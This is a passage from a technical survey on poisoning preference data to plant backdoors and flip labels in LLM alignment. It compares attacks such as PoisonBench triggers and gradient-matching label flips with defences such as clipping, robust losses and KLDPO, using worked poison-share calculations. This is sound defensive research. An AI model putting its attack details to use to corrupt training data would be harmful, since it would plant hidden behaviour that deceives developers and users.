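Pathmanathan and colleagues found DPO and PPO about equally vulnerable to random poisoning. Both acquired the backdoor when roughly 4% to 5% of the pairs were poisoned, and they produced similar harm scores when 10% were. In the 10% comparison, the researchers trained the reward model and PPO for one epoch each, and DPO for two because it has no reward-model stage.

Selecting which pairs to poison helped the attack more under DPO than in RLHF. Under DPO, it reduced the number of pairs needed severalfold. For RLHF, Rando and Tramèr selected pairs with a large reward gap and got results close to those of random pairs. In the reward-model table above, selection weakened the attack at 0.5% and strengthened it at 3%.

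The gradient coefficient does not explain this contrast, because a reward model has the same kind of loss as DPO and weights flipped pairs in the same way. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF make it robust to efficient attacks. This fits the earlier finding that randomly poisoning 0.5% of the pairs already reverses the reward model's ranking. The obstacle for the attacker is therefore the PPO stage, where the margins of the original pairs have no direct effect.

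The evidence for this contrast is still indirect. Rando and Tramèr tested selection under PPO, while Pathmanathan and colleagues tested it under DPO, using different scores to select pairs and different measures of harm. Neither group trained models with both methods on the same selected pairs.

Some newer reinforcement learning methods do without preference labels. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each prompt and learns from their relative scores. When a fixed rule supplies the scores, for example by checking a mathematics answer, an attacker has no labels to flip. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this version of GRPO as essentially robust to preference poisoning by construction, but notes that an attacker can still poison it when untrusted computers generate the responses. The protection also covers only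 tasks that a rule can score, and developers who want a model to be polite or harmless usually still need some form of preference judgement.

### Twenty-two models under DPO

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on poisoned data for *PoisonBench*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2025. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Both main attacks used a trigger, so the results concern backdoors, not random label flips.

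The first attack rewrote the chosen responses in 3% of the pairs to mention a target, either a company or a political subject. Success is how much more often the trained model mentions the target after the trigger. Averaged over four targets, this increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5 9B to 82 for Qwen1.5 14B.

The second attack swapped the labels of 5% of the pairs so that the chosen response was worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. It prioritized pairs whose responses were similar in overall quality, because those swaps are less conspicuous. This is nearly the opposite of selecting by margin, yet the attack still worked on every model to some extent. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present, while honesty scores fell by at most 12.

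The Qwen2.5 family offers the longest series of sizes. The second row is the drop in the attacked quality, averaged over the four qualities.

| Attack | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mention, average success | 8.0 | 29.2 | 15.7 | 31.0 | 78.3 | 54.0 |
| Swapped labels, average drop | 16.3 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 30.9 | 33.5 |

In this family, larger models were mostly more vulnerable, and vulnerability rose steadily with size under swapped labels. In other families, larger models were less vulnerable to planted mentions. Llama 2 fell from 67 at 7B to 12 at 13B, and Yi-1.5 fell from 2.3 at 6B to 0.7 at 9B. A developer therefore cannot rely on choosing a larger or smaller model for protection.

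Low attack success rates are also weak evidence of safety, because they depend on the trigger. For one planted company, Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama 3 8B, each with the same share of poisoned pairs, and success ranged from 5% to 97%. Triggers that did not fit the surrounding text tended to work best.

They also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship, meaning that the logarithm of how often the model makes the planted mention rises in a straight line with the share. For one company on Llama 3 8B, the fitted line is

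log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of responses with the mention and r is the poisoned fraction of the data. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The line gives 0.06% of responses without poisoning, 0.12% with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, 4.5% with 3% and 79% with 5%.

Fu and colleagues take the relationship as a sign that even a small amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The fitted line supports this only in relative terms. When 0.5% of the data is poisoned, the mention becomes twice as common but remains very rare, and most of the growth comes between 3% and 5%. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, since for a political subject on the same model it passes 100% of responses before the poisoned share reaches 3%.

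### How many added pairs the theory requires

Nika and colleagues ask how many pairs an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen target policy. Their attacker knows the data and the training method, and can write a pair of responses with any desired feature difference. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the policy is log-linear. The training loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the reward parameters for RLHF, or the squared distance between the policy and the reference model for DPO.

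The gradient coefficient limits what each added pair can achieve. Training will stop at the target parameters only if all the gradients cancel there. The clean pairs and the penalty push away from the target, and the added pairs must push back equally hard. An added pair with margin x at the target has a coefficient of σ(−x), and its useful pull is

x · σ(−x) = x/(1 + e^x).

Making the two responses more different raises x but lowers the coefficient. Their product is largest at x ≈ 1.28, where it is about 0.28. The attacker therefore needs at least P/0.28 pairs, where P is the total push from the clean data and the penalty. An attacker who can write ideal pairs needs only slightly more than this.

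For RLHF with a penalty for leaving the reference model, Nika and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of added pairs is

(λ‖ω‖² + 2n‖ω‖)/0.28,

rounded up, where n is the number of clean pairs and ‖ω‖ is the length of the reward parameters that produce the target policy. This is their result for single responses, the case that matters for comparison with DPO. For DPO they prove that the attacker needs at least about

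λD²/0.28 − n

pairs, where D is the distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's, less a small allowance for an inexact match.

These bounds are loose for datasets of realistic size. With λ = 1, ‖ω‖ = D = 3 and 10,000 clean pairs, the first formula guarantees success in RLHF with about 215,000 added pairs, more than 20 times the original dataset. The second gives a negative number, so it doesn't rule out a successful attack on DPO with a single added pair. The experiments poisoned a few per cent of pairs, which is well inside this range. The number of added pairs that suffices grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, but the lower bound for DPO falls as the clean dataset grows. The bounds therefore don't show that an attacker needs a number of added pairs proportional to the size of the dataset, although Yang and colleagues cite this work for that claim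 in their paper on attacks.

Nika and colleagues also prove that an attack on DPO needs at least κ times as many poisoned pairs as an attack on RLHF, where κ grows with the distance between the target policy and the reference model. They base their view that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model on this result. With many clean pairs, κ is negative and the bound is uninformative. With no clean pairs and the same features for both methods, κ is about 1/β², or 100 when β is 0.1. But much of that factor comes from applying the same λ to different quantities. The reward parameters that produce a given policy are β times as long as the change in the policy's parameters, so the penalty on them is β² times as large. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect DPO to be safer in practice. It also doesn't cover label flips, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work.

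### Choosing flips to match a target gradient

Yang and colleagues study label flips in their May 2026 paper. They again assume a log-linear policy, where each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector. The attacker picks a target policy and computes g, the gradient of the clean training loss at that policy. If the changes from the flips add up to −g, the total gradient at the target is zero and training ends there. If the sum is off by a small amount, training ends near the target, at a distance of at most that error divided by the curvature of the loss.

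One flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips. If β is 0.1 and g has length 20, that is 100 flips. The attacker can reach this minimum only if the flip vectors all point in the needed direction. Yang and colleagues prove a stricter condition based on coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two flip vectors. With a coherence of 0.2, the same target requires at least 222 flips. Datasets with varied pairs are harder to attack in this sense, because no small group of flips consistently moves the gradient in one direction.

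Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) looks for the smallest set but is practical only for small numbers of pairs. The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A) works within a fixed budget and adds one flip at a time, choosing each by how well its vector matches the part of the target still missing. Yang and colleagues prove that BMP-A finds the right flips when coherence is low enough, and in simulations it often found them even when coherence was well above that limit.

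Both attacks were tested on small subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains Reddit questions and answers. On a subset of 50 pairs, both found exactly the 7 pairs that had to be flipped. A larger test of BMP-A used 401 pairs, with 10 flips to find. After retraining with the flips that the attacks found, the policy was about 0.012 from the target. On the 50-pair subset, the attacked policy was 0.224 from the one trained on clean data.

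These tests show that the attacks can recover a set of flips known to work. Yang and colleagues built each target by choosing the flips and computing their result, so every target was reachable. A real attacker would start with a harmful behaviour and might find that no practically small set of flips produces it. The log-linear model is also much simpler than a language model. Still, the method is the clearest example of an attack that exploits direction as well as size. The section on trimming covers the defences that Yang and colleagues later developed against this kind of label flip.

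### Larger and newer models

The largest language model in these experiments is Qwen2.5 32B, and neither attack on it selected pairs by margin. Results for selection by margin cover only models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and results for gradient matching cover only log-linear models. It is unclear whether poisoning 0.5% of the pairs would be enough for a selective attack on a model many times larger.

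Recent work has mostly extended the attacks to new settings without moving to much larger models. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons the DPO training of four models that take images and text, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, by making small changes to the images in preference pairs. *TPO* (2026) compares random flips with flips chosen by margin, at rates of 10% to 40%, on small models, including one with 0.5 billion parameters. The DPO experiments in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, like those of Pathmanathan and colleagues, used LoRA, so the results may differ when developers train all the parameters.

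Another open question is whether larger datasets protect a model. If an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs, poisoning 0.5% of a dataset of 10 million pairs would take 50,000 pairs, far more than a single annotator could supply. If a few hundred pairs are enough at any dataset size, collecting more clean data would help little. Rando and Tramèr's comparison of one and two PPO epochs suggests that the share matters more, but it varied the number of passes over a single dataset, not the dataset's size. They also used responses written by other models. In commercial pipelines, annotators often compare responses from the model being trained, which would let an attacker adapt between rounds.

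## Importance weights, weights that favour hard pairs, and weight clipping

Many preference datasets contain responses from models other than the one being trained. Plain DPO doesn't account for this, whereas importance weights favour pairs that the trained model might have written itself. A second family of weights, from worst-case training, gives the most weight to pairs with a high loss. Neither family was designed to defend against wrong labels. Importance weights usually stay the same when someone swaps a pair's labels, while weights that favour hard pairs can greatly magnify the effect of the swap.

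### WPO

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) imitates training on the model's own responses while using a fixed dataset. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) derive it from a hypothetical procedure that picks a prompt at random, has the current model write two responses, and keeps them only if the dataset has a label for exactly that pair. Over many draws, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to the product of the model's probabilities for the two responses. WPO skips the sampling and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by this product.

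The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously between responses, so WPO uses an average over its tokens:

w(x, y) = exp[(1/|y|) · Σ log π(token)],

where |y| is the number of tokens and each token's probability depends on the text before it. The default version also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. A response the model wrote itself then gets a weight near 1 even on prompts where the model is unsure what to write.

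WPO treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by making both responses less likely. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the method changes how much each pair contributes but keeps DPO's objective of widening the margin.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on about 63,000 preference pairs from other models. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers measured ordinary response quality and did not deliberately corrupt any labels.

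The gradient of the WPO loss for one pair is

−β · w(x, chosen) · w(x, rejected) · σ(−m) · d.

Swapping the labels reverses m and d but doesn't change the product of the two weights. Random flips are therefore unrelated to the weights, and their poison share stays about the same as under plain DPO. In the earlier example of one flipped pair among 100, with a true margin of 3, the share stays at 17% if all pairs have equal importance weights. It rises to 29% if the flipped pair has twice the weight of the others, and falls to 9% if it has half.

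Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting pairs by only one of the two responses. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response was worse than plain DPO in most settings. With these variants, flipping a pair's label does change its weight. If the better response has a weight of 0.6 and the worse one 0.4, weighting by the chosen response gives the correctly labelled pair 0.6 and its flipped version 0.4. Weighting by the rejected response, which works better on clean data, reverses these weights, so the flipped pair would get 50% more weight than the correct one.

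### Ratios to the model that wrote the data

An importance weight is strictly a ratio, the probability of a sample under one distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it was drawn from. Weighting samples this way gives an estimate of an average under the first distribution. WPO leaves out the denominator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that WPO's weight is a correct adjustment only if the data came from a model that made all responses equally likely.

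Their own method applies the full ratio to the reward model in RLHF. As the language model changes, its responses become less like those on which the reward model was trained. The method retrains the reward model from time to time, giving each pair the weight

w = [π_now(chosen|x) · π_now(rejected|x)] / [π_old(chosen|x) · π_old(rejected|x)],

where π_old is the model that wrote the responses. The derivation starts from the joint probability of the prompt, the responses and the label. The probability of the label cancels because annotators are assumed to judge a given pair in the same way under both distributions. Poisoning breaks this assumption. To correct for an attacker's labels, the weight would also need the probability of the recorded label under honest annotation, divided by its probability in the poisoned data, and both are unknown.

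Ackermann and colleagues also bound the error of the retrained reward model. The bound is proportional to the largest possible weight, so a few very large weights can make the bound useless even when the labels are correct. One remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the weights more equal but introduces some bias.

Another remedy is weight clipping, which sets a ceiling on the weight of any one pair. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply it to IS-DPO, a version of DPO that weights each pair by the product of the two responses' probability ratios to the reference model. On a summarization task with Llama 3.2 3B, the best ceiling they tested was about 2.7. They warn that a much higher ceiling can let a few pairs dominate training. *SIPO* (2025) clips importance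 weights when training image-generating diffusion models on preferences, also to stabilize training.

The IS-DPO weight depends on the sum of the two log-probability ratios, while the margin depends on their difference. If the log-ratio has fallen to −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, the margin is 1 at β = 0.1, but the weight is e^(−20), or about two billionths, so the pair has practically dropped out of training. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell as training progressed, and they attribute the method's resistance to overtraining partly to this effect. Swapping the labels doesn't change the sum, so a flipped pair gets the same weight as it would with the correct labels.

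### Which poisoned pairs importance weights would favour

Importance weights would probably help an attacker whose pairs resemble the model's own output, although this is an inference from the formulas and not an experimental result. WPO gives weights near 1 to responses from the model in training and lower weights to many responses from other models, so a malicious annotator who compares the training model's responses has an advantage. An attacker who adds responses could get a similar advantage by using text from a closely related model. Awkward responses with a planted message would tend to get lower weights.

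WPO can give a harmful response substantial weight even when a well-behaved model is very unlikely to produce it, because WPO averages the probability over tokens. Suppose a harmful response has 200 tokens. The model gives each of the first five a probability of 0.001, because it would normally refuse, and each of the rest 0.6, because they follow naturally from the opening. The geometric mean is 0.51, compared with 0.6 for a response of the same length whose tokens all have probability 0.6. If the weight were based on the probability of the whole response, the harmful response would get about 10¹⁴ times less weight than the other one.

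Weights in the default version of WPO can also exceed 1. If the most likely next token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, the average probability of a sampled token is 0.255. Choosing the most likely token therefore contributes a factor of 0.5/0.255, or almost 2, so very predictable text can get more weight than the model's typical output.

Importance weights also change during training. As the model learns to give a planted response higher probability, the response's importance weight tends to rise, while the gradient coefficient σ(−m) falls. The pair may therefore keep influencing the model for longer than it would under plain DPO.

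### KLDPO

Weights that favour hard pairs come from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among data distributions close to the observed one. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such methods for models whose users' preferences differ from those of the people who labelled the training data.

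Kullback-Leibler DPO (KLDPO) considers every reweighting of the dataset within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of equal weights, and trains on the one with the highest average loss. To find it, suppose pair i has loss l_i and gets a share p_i of the total weight. The worst case maximizes the average loss Σ p_i l_i minus τ times the divergence from equal weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives weights proportional to exp(l_i/τ), which Xu and colleagues write as

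weight_i ∝ exp[(l_i − mean loss)/τ].

A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the hardest pairs. At τ = 0.05, a pair gets twice the weight of another if its loss is only 0.035 higher. Subtracting the mean has no effect once the weights are scaled to sum to one, as they are in the published algorithm. But it matters if a developer caps the unscaled weights, because the mean then affects which pairs reach the cap.

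Yang and colleagues used such a version in their comparison of defences, with τ = 0.05 and a ceiling of 10. In the 100-pair example at a margin of 3, each clean pair has a loss of 0.049, the flipped pair has 3.049, and the mean is 0.079. The weights are therefore

- clean pair: exp(−0.03/0.05) = 0.55
- flipped pair: exp(2.97/0.05) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵, which the ceiling reduces to 10.

Multiplying by the gradient coefficients gives 99 × 0.55 × 0.047 = 2.58 for all the clean pairs together and 10 × 0.953 = 9.53 for the flipped one. The poison share is 9.53/(9.53 + 2.58), or about 79%, compared with 17% under plain DPO. Without a ceiling it would be almost 100%, and with a ceiling of 1 it would be 27%. The 27% is still above plain DPO's 17% because KLDPO also reduces the weights of the clean pairs.

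| True margin | Plain DPO | KLDPO, ceiling 1 | KLDPO, ceiling 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 10% | 53% |
| 3 | 17% | 27% | 79% |
| 4 | 36% | 55% | 92% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 98% |

These figures use the mean loss of all 100 pairs, and the effect is stronger in small batches. In a batch of 16, the flipped pair raises the mean loss enough to cut each clean pair's weight to about 0.02. The flipped pair's share of that batch is then 99.8%, compared with 57% under plain DPO.

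Such a large share would also shrink the margin. If all 100 pairs were copies of one comparison, the true margin would settle at about 4.6 under plain DPO, but at 1.9 under KLDPO with a ceiling of 10. Without a ceiling it would settle at 0.22, and the model would prefer the better response with only 55% probability, although 99 of the 100 labels support it.

This caution also biases the model on clean data. If 20% of honest annotators prefer the other response, plain DPO reproduces the 80% preference for the majority response, while KLDPO at τ = 0.05 reduces it to about 52%. In effect, KLDPO trains for a population in which the minority might be nearly as large as the majority. That may be reasonable when user preferences could shift, but a poisoned pair also looks like an underrepresented minority. Dr. DPO, a robust loss covered in the next section, weights pairs in the opposite direction.

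KLDPO would probably help a backdoor mainly early in training, while the poisoned pairs still contradict the model's preferences and get large weights. Once the model has learned the trigger, the pairs' loss and weight fall.

The published gains for KLDPO come from a different kind of test. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation towards anger. Plain DPO deteriorated, while KLDPO stayed stable. In another, they used a reward model to label the best and worst of ten responses. KLDPO raised the instruction-following score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but at the same setting its score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 0.44 to 0.36. When labels come from a wide gap in reward, a pair with a high loss is more likely to be difficult than mislabelled, so giving it extra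 weight makes sense.

### WDPO

The second method of Xu and colleagues, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), allows the worst case to alter the data points slightly instead of reweighting them. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one must move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. For small movements, training for the worst case is approximately the same as adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

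ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z l(z)‖²).

Here ρ sets the allowed movement, and ∇_z l(z) measures how quickly a pair's loss changes with its input representation. The penalty favours models whose losses are not sensitive to small changes in the data.

WDPO has no explicit example weights, but the gradient of its penalty changes how much each pair influences training. In log-linear policies, the squared sensitivity of a pair's loss is proportional to β²σ(−m)²D, where D is the squared distance between the current and the reference parameters. Yang and colleagues implemented the penalty as 2ρ times the average of this squared sensitivity, without taking the square root.

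The penalty multiplies the pair's ordinary gradient by

1 + 4ρβ²D · σ(m)σ(−m).

This factor is the same for m and −m, so a flip does not change it. With ρ = 0.01, β = 1 and a parameter distance of 10 from the reference model, the factor is 2 at a margin of 0 and 1.18 at margins of 3 and −3. In the 100-pair example, this part of the gradient leaves the poison share at 17%.

The penalty also pulls the parameters back towards the reference model, with a strength proportional to σ(−m)². This factor is 0.907 for the flipped pair at a margin of −3 and 0.0022 for each clean pair, so the flipped pair accounts for about 80% of the pull. A contradicted label therefore makes WDPO keep the model closer to the reference model, instead of pushing it much harder towards the wrong response. This also undoes some correct learning. Xu and colleagues tested WDPO on models with up to 3 billion parameters and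 reported only KLDPO at 8 billion because of computing limits.

*TPO*, a 2026 successor, combines worst cases for shifts in the prompts, shifts in group sizes and changes in the labels. For the labels, the worst case can move a probability of up to ρ to the opposite label. Swapping a label raises the loss by the margin m, so this adds ρm to the loss of a pair with a positive margin and nothing to one with a negative margin. The clean pair's coefficient therefore falls from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ρ, while a flipped pair with a negative margin keeps its full coefficient. Allowing for label uncertainty in this way can strengthen an existing flip. With ρ = 0.02, this part of the method alone raises the poison share in the 100-pair example from 17% to 26%.

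### What a ceiling on weights guarantees

A ceiling gives a simple bound on poison share. Suppose K pairs are poisoned and no weight can exceed c. A poisoned pair contributes its weight times σ(−m), and since σ(−m) is less than 1, the K pairs contribute less than Kc in total. If the weighted coefficients of the clean pairs sum to S, then

poison share < Kc/(Kc + S).

The bound holds for any choice of poisoned pairs, so it covers targeted as well as random flips. In the KLDPO example, K = 1 and S = 2.58. The bound is 80% for a ceiling of 10 and 28% for a ceiling of 1, close to the actual shares of 79% and 27%.

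The guarantee weakens during training because S shrinks as the model learns the clean pairs. At a margin of 5, S is 0.24, and the bound for a ceiling of 1 rises from 28% to 80%. Lowering the ceiling cannot bring the share below that of plain DPO, because a ceiling below the clean pairs' weights caps them too and makes all the weights equal. The share under plain DPO is 17% at a margin of 3 and 60% at a margin of 5.

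The poisoned pairs can also reduce S. Flipping 10 of the 100 pairs at a margin of 3 raises the mean loss by 0.3. KLDPO then cuts each clean pair's weight to about 0.0025, and the poison share exceeds 99.9% even with a ceiling of 10.

A relative ceiling would avoid this weakness. If no pair may supply more than a fraction q of the summed weighted coefficients in an update, K poisoned pairs can supply at most Kq of that sum, however small S becomes. With 1,000 pairs and q = 0.2%, five poisoned pairs would supply at most 1%. The ceiling would also limit difficult clean pairs, and the developer would still need to estimate K to know how much protection it gives.

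A pair's effect also depends on the length of its gradient direction d, which neither kind of ceiling limits. In the log-linear policies of Yang and colleagues, this length can be anywhere from 0 to 2. If the flipped pair's direction is three times as long as those of the clean pairs, its share of the summed gradient lengths under KLDPO with a ceiling of 1 rises from 27% to 53%. An attacker can look for such pairs without changing the weights.

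### Clipping gradients and probability ratios

Clipping each pair's gradient limits its length directly. If a gradient g is longer than a limit C, the developer multiplies it by C/‖g‖, which shortens it to C without changing its direction. K poisoned pairs can then contribute at most KC to the summed gradient, whatever their weights, margins or features. Swapping one label changes the sum by at most 2C.

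In the 100-pair example with plain DPO, gradient lengths can be measured in units where a coefficient of 1 gives a length of 1. Clipping at 0.1 leaves the clean gradients at 0.047 and shortens the flipped gradient from 0.953 to 0.1, which cuts its share of the total from 17% to 2.1%. At a margin of 5, its share after clipping is 13%. A fixed limit therefore also becomes less effective as the clean gradients shrink, though it weakens much less than a ceiling of 1 on the weights. Clipping also does not stop poisoned gradients from reinforcing one another.

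Clipping each pair's gradient separately differs from the gradient clipping that most developers already use, which limits the length of a whole batch's combined gradient. Batch clipping shortens the clean and poisoned contributions by the same factor, so the poison share doesn't change. Clipping pairs separately requires a gradient for each pair, which takes more memory or time in a large language model. It also reduces the influence of clean pairs that are difficult for the model.

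PPO clips something else. It compares the current model with the one that generated the responses, through the ratio r = π_new/π_old. Its objective is

min[r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A],

where the advantage A is positive for a response that scores better than expected and negative for one that scores worse. With ε = 0.2, once a positive advantage has raised the probability by 20%, the clipped term no longer depends on the model and the gradient becomes zero. A negative advantage stops having an effect after a fall of 20%.

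This limits how far the model moves before it generates new responses, but not how much training relies on the preference labels. If poisoned pairs have taught the reward model to score a harmful response highly, A is still positive and PPO still makes that response more likely. PPO's ratio clipping can slow the learning of a wrong preference, but it doesn't correct it. If the limit applied to the whole response and each round raised its probability as far as allowed, a response that started at 1% would pass 50% after 22 rounds.

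A similar ceiling in IS-DPO has a different effect, because a pair at the ceiling continues to update the model with the maximum weight. Reinforcement learning methods also differ in how they clip. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips the importance weight of a whole response between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares token-level and response-level corrections that either clip or drop extreme ratios. In all these cases, the ratio measures how much the model has changed since it generated the response, so a response with a wrong score can have a ratio of exactly 1.

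## Robust losses that discount contradicted pairs

KLDPO gives extra weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Robust losses are instead based on the idea that a label the model strongly contradicts is probably wrong. Dr. DPO, ROPO and Hölder-DPO reduce a pair's weight as the contradiction grows. The older cDPO and rDPO apply one assumed error rate to the whole dataset and hardly discount contradicted pairs, even though they are also meant to handle wrong labels.

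### Correcting for an assumed error rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. If the developer assumes that a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the loss for one pair is

(1 − e) · [−log σ(m)] + e · [−log σ(−m)].

The derivative of the first term with respect to m is −(1 − e)σ(−m), and the derivative of the second is eσ(m). Because σ(m) = 1 − σ(−m), their sum is −(σ(−m) − e), so the gradient coefficient is σ(−m) − e. This coefficient is zero at a margin of log((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for e = 0.1. At larger margins it is negative, and training on the pair lowers its margin.

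Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced rDPO in 2024. It subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

{(1 − e) · [−log σ(m)] − e · [−log σ(−m)]} / (1 − 2e).

Its gradient coefficient is

[(1 − e)σ(−m) + eσ(m)] / (1 − 2e) = σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e).

So cDPO subtracts a constant from plain DPO's coefficient, while rDPO adds one. At e = 0.3, the rDPO coefficient runs from 0.75 for a pair the model has fully learned to 1.75 for one it completely contradicts. Even a fitted pair keeps pulling, because its loss falls without limit as the margin grows. (Fujisawa and colleagues print the cDPO loss with rDPO's minus sign, but a strongly contradicted pair has a coefficient of 1 − e with either sign.)

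The added constant makes rDPO correct on average under random flips. Write k for e/(1 − 2e), and suppose that a pair has margin m under its right label and that chance flips the label with probability e. The expected pull towards the better response is

(1 − e)[σ(−m) + k] − e[σ(m) + k] = σ(−m),

which is plain DPO's pull with the right label. In the earlier example, where 20% random flips weaken an 80% preference to 68%, plain DPO learns 68% and rDPO recovers 80%. But cDPO learns only 61%, because it smooths labels that the flips have already weakened.

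Experiments on a small model are consistent with this ordering. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* also tests cDPO and rDPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with random label flips, giving both methods the true flip rate. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels.

| Loss | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
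| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovers only part of the loss. Its correction is exact for an average over many possible sets of flips, whereas a training run sees one set and can fit the individual errors in it. Each error also counts for more. Swapping a label changes the gradient by 1/(1 − 2e) times as much as under plain DPO, or 2.5 times at e = 0.3. Under cDPO the factor is 1 − 2e, or 0.4.

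rDPO can still reduce the poison share. In the example of one flipped pair among 100, with a true margin of 3, the share falls from 17% to 6% at e = 0.1. The flipped pair's coefficient actually rises from 0.95 to 1.08, but each clean pair's coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.17.

rDPO is sensitive to the assumed flip rate e. If the observed preference is q, it learns (q − e)/(1 − 2e). For q = 68%, assuming 30% flips instead of 20% raises the learned preference from 80% to 95%, and assuming 32% or more makes the margin grow without limit. Liang and colleagues point out that rDPO tolerates noise only when e equals the true flip rate, and cDPO only when e is 0.5, where it learns a preference of 50% for every pair regardless of the labels.

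### Dr. DPO

Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the pairs in a different way. Its loss is

−β′ · log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′)),

where β′ is a setting separate from DPO's β. Differentiating gives each pair the coefficient

w · σ(−m), where w = σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′).

Since a pair's DPO loss l is −log σ(m), Dr. DPO's weight w is proportional to exp(−l/β′). This has the same form as KLDPO's exp(l/τ) but with the sign of the exponent reversed, so Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with low loss.

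At a true margin of m, a flipped pair's coefficient is e^(m(1 − 1/β′)) times a clean pair's. As β′ grows, this ratio approaches plain DPO's e^m. At β′ = 1 the ratio is 1 at every margin, so the flipped pair's share in the 100-pair example returns to 1%. At β′ = 0.5 and a margin of 3, the share is 0.05%.

### ROPO

ROPO combines a robust loss with data filtering. Liang and colleagues wanted a coefficient that resembles DPO's for ordinary pairs but falls when the model strongly contradicts the label. They chose

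[4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m)).

Integrating this gives a weighted sum of the DPO loss and σ(−m), with the second term weighted α times as heavily. The factor in front sets the largest possible coefficient to 1. With the paper's main setting of α = 14, the coefficient peaks at a margin of about −0.14, where the model is almost undecided, and then falls towards 0.25 as the contradiction grows. Because this limit is above zero, ROPO does not redescend.

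In the 100-pair example, the flipped pair's poison share is 2.3% at a margin of 3 and 10% at a margin of 5, compared with 17% and 60% under plain DPO.

The full method also drops the pairs with the highest losses, 20% of the dataset in the main experiments. For each dropped pair, the model writes new responses to the prompt, and the method adds one new pair in which an original response is preferred to one of the model's.

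### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to redescend, so that a flipped pair's influence fades to zero as the model contradicts its label ever more strongly. Plain DPO minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed preferences and the model's, which heavily penalizes observations that the model considers improbable. Hölder-DPO replaces it with the density power divergence, a measure from robust statistics. The loss for one pair is

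−(1 + γ)σ(m)^γ + γσ(m)^(1+γ).

The loss lies between −1 and 0, so even the most strongly contradicted label can add only a limited amount, whereas DPO's loss keeps growing. The paper's influence formula multiplies DPO's coefficient, σ(−m), by σ(m)^γ. For a contradicted pair, σ(m) is close to zero, and so is the product.

The published training loss behaves somewhat differently. Its derivative gives the coefficient

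γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)²,

with an additional factor of σ(−m). In the theory, the loss's second term is an integral over all possible pairs, which a flipped pair does not affect. In the implementation, it is an average over the training pairs, flipped ones included. Fujisawa and colleagues list this coarse approximation as a limitation.

Both versions redescend, but they give different poison shares. The theoretical coefficient of a flipped pair is e^(m(1 − γ)) times that of a clean pair. For the loss as trained, the ratio is e^(m(2 − γ)), which equals 1 at the default γ = 2, as it does for Dr. DPO at β′ = 1.

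The table compares the losses. The last column shows the flipped pair's share in the 100-pair example, with a true margin of 3 and a true flip rate of 1%.

| Loss | Gradient coefficient | Fully learned pair | Fully contradicted pair | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0 | 1 | 17% |
| cDPO, e = 0.01 | σ(−m) − e | −0.01 | 0.99 | 20% |
| rDPO, e = 0.01 | σ(−m) + e/(1 − 2e) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 14% |
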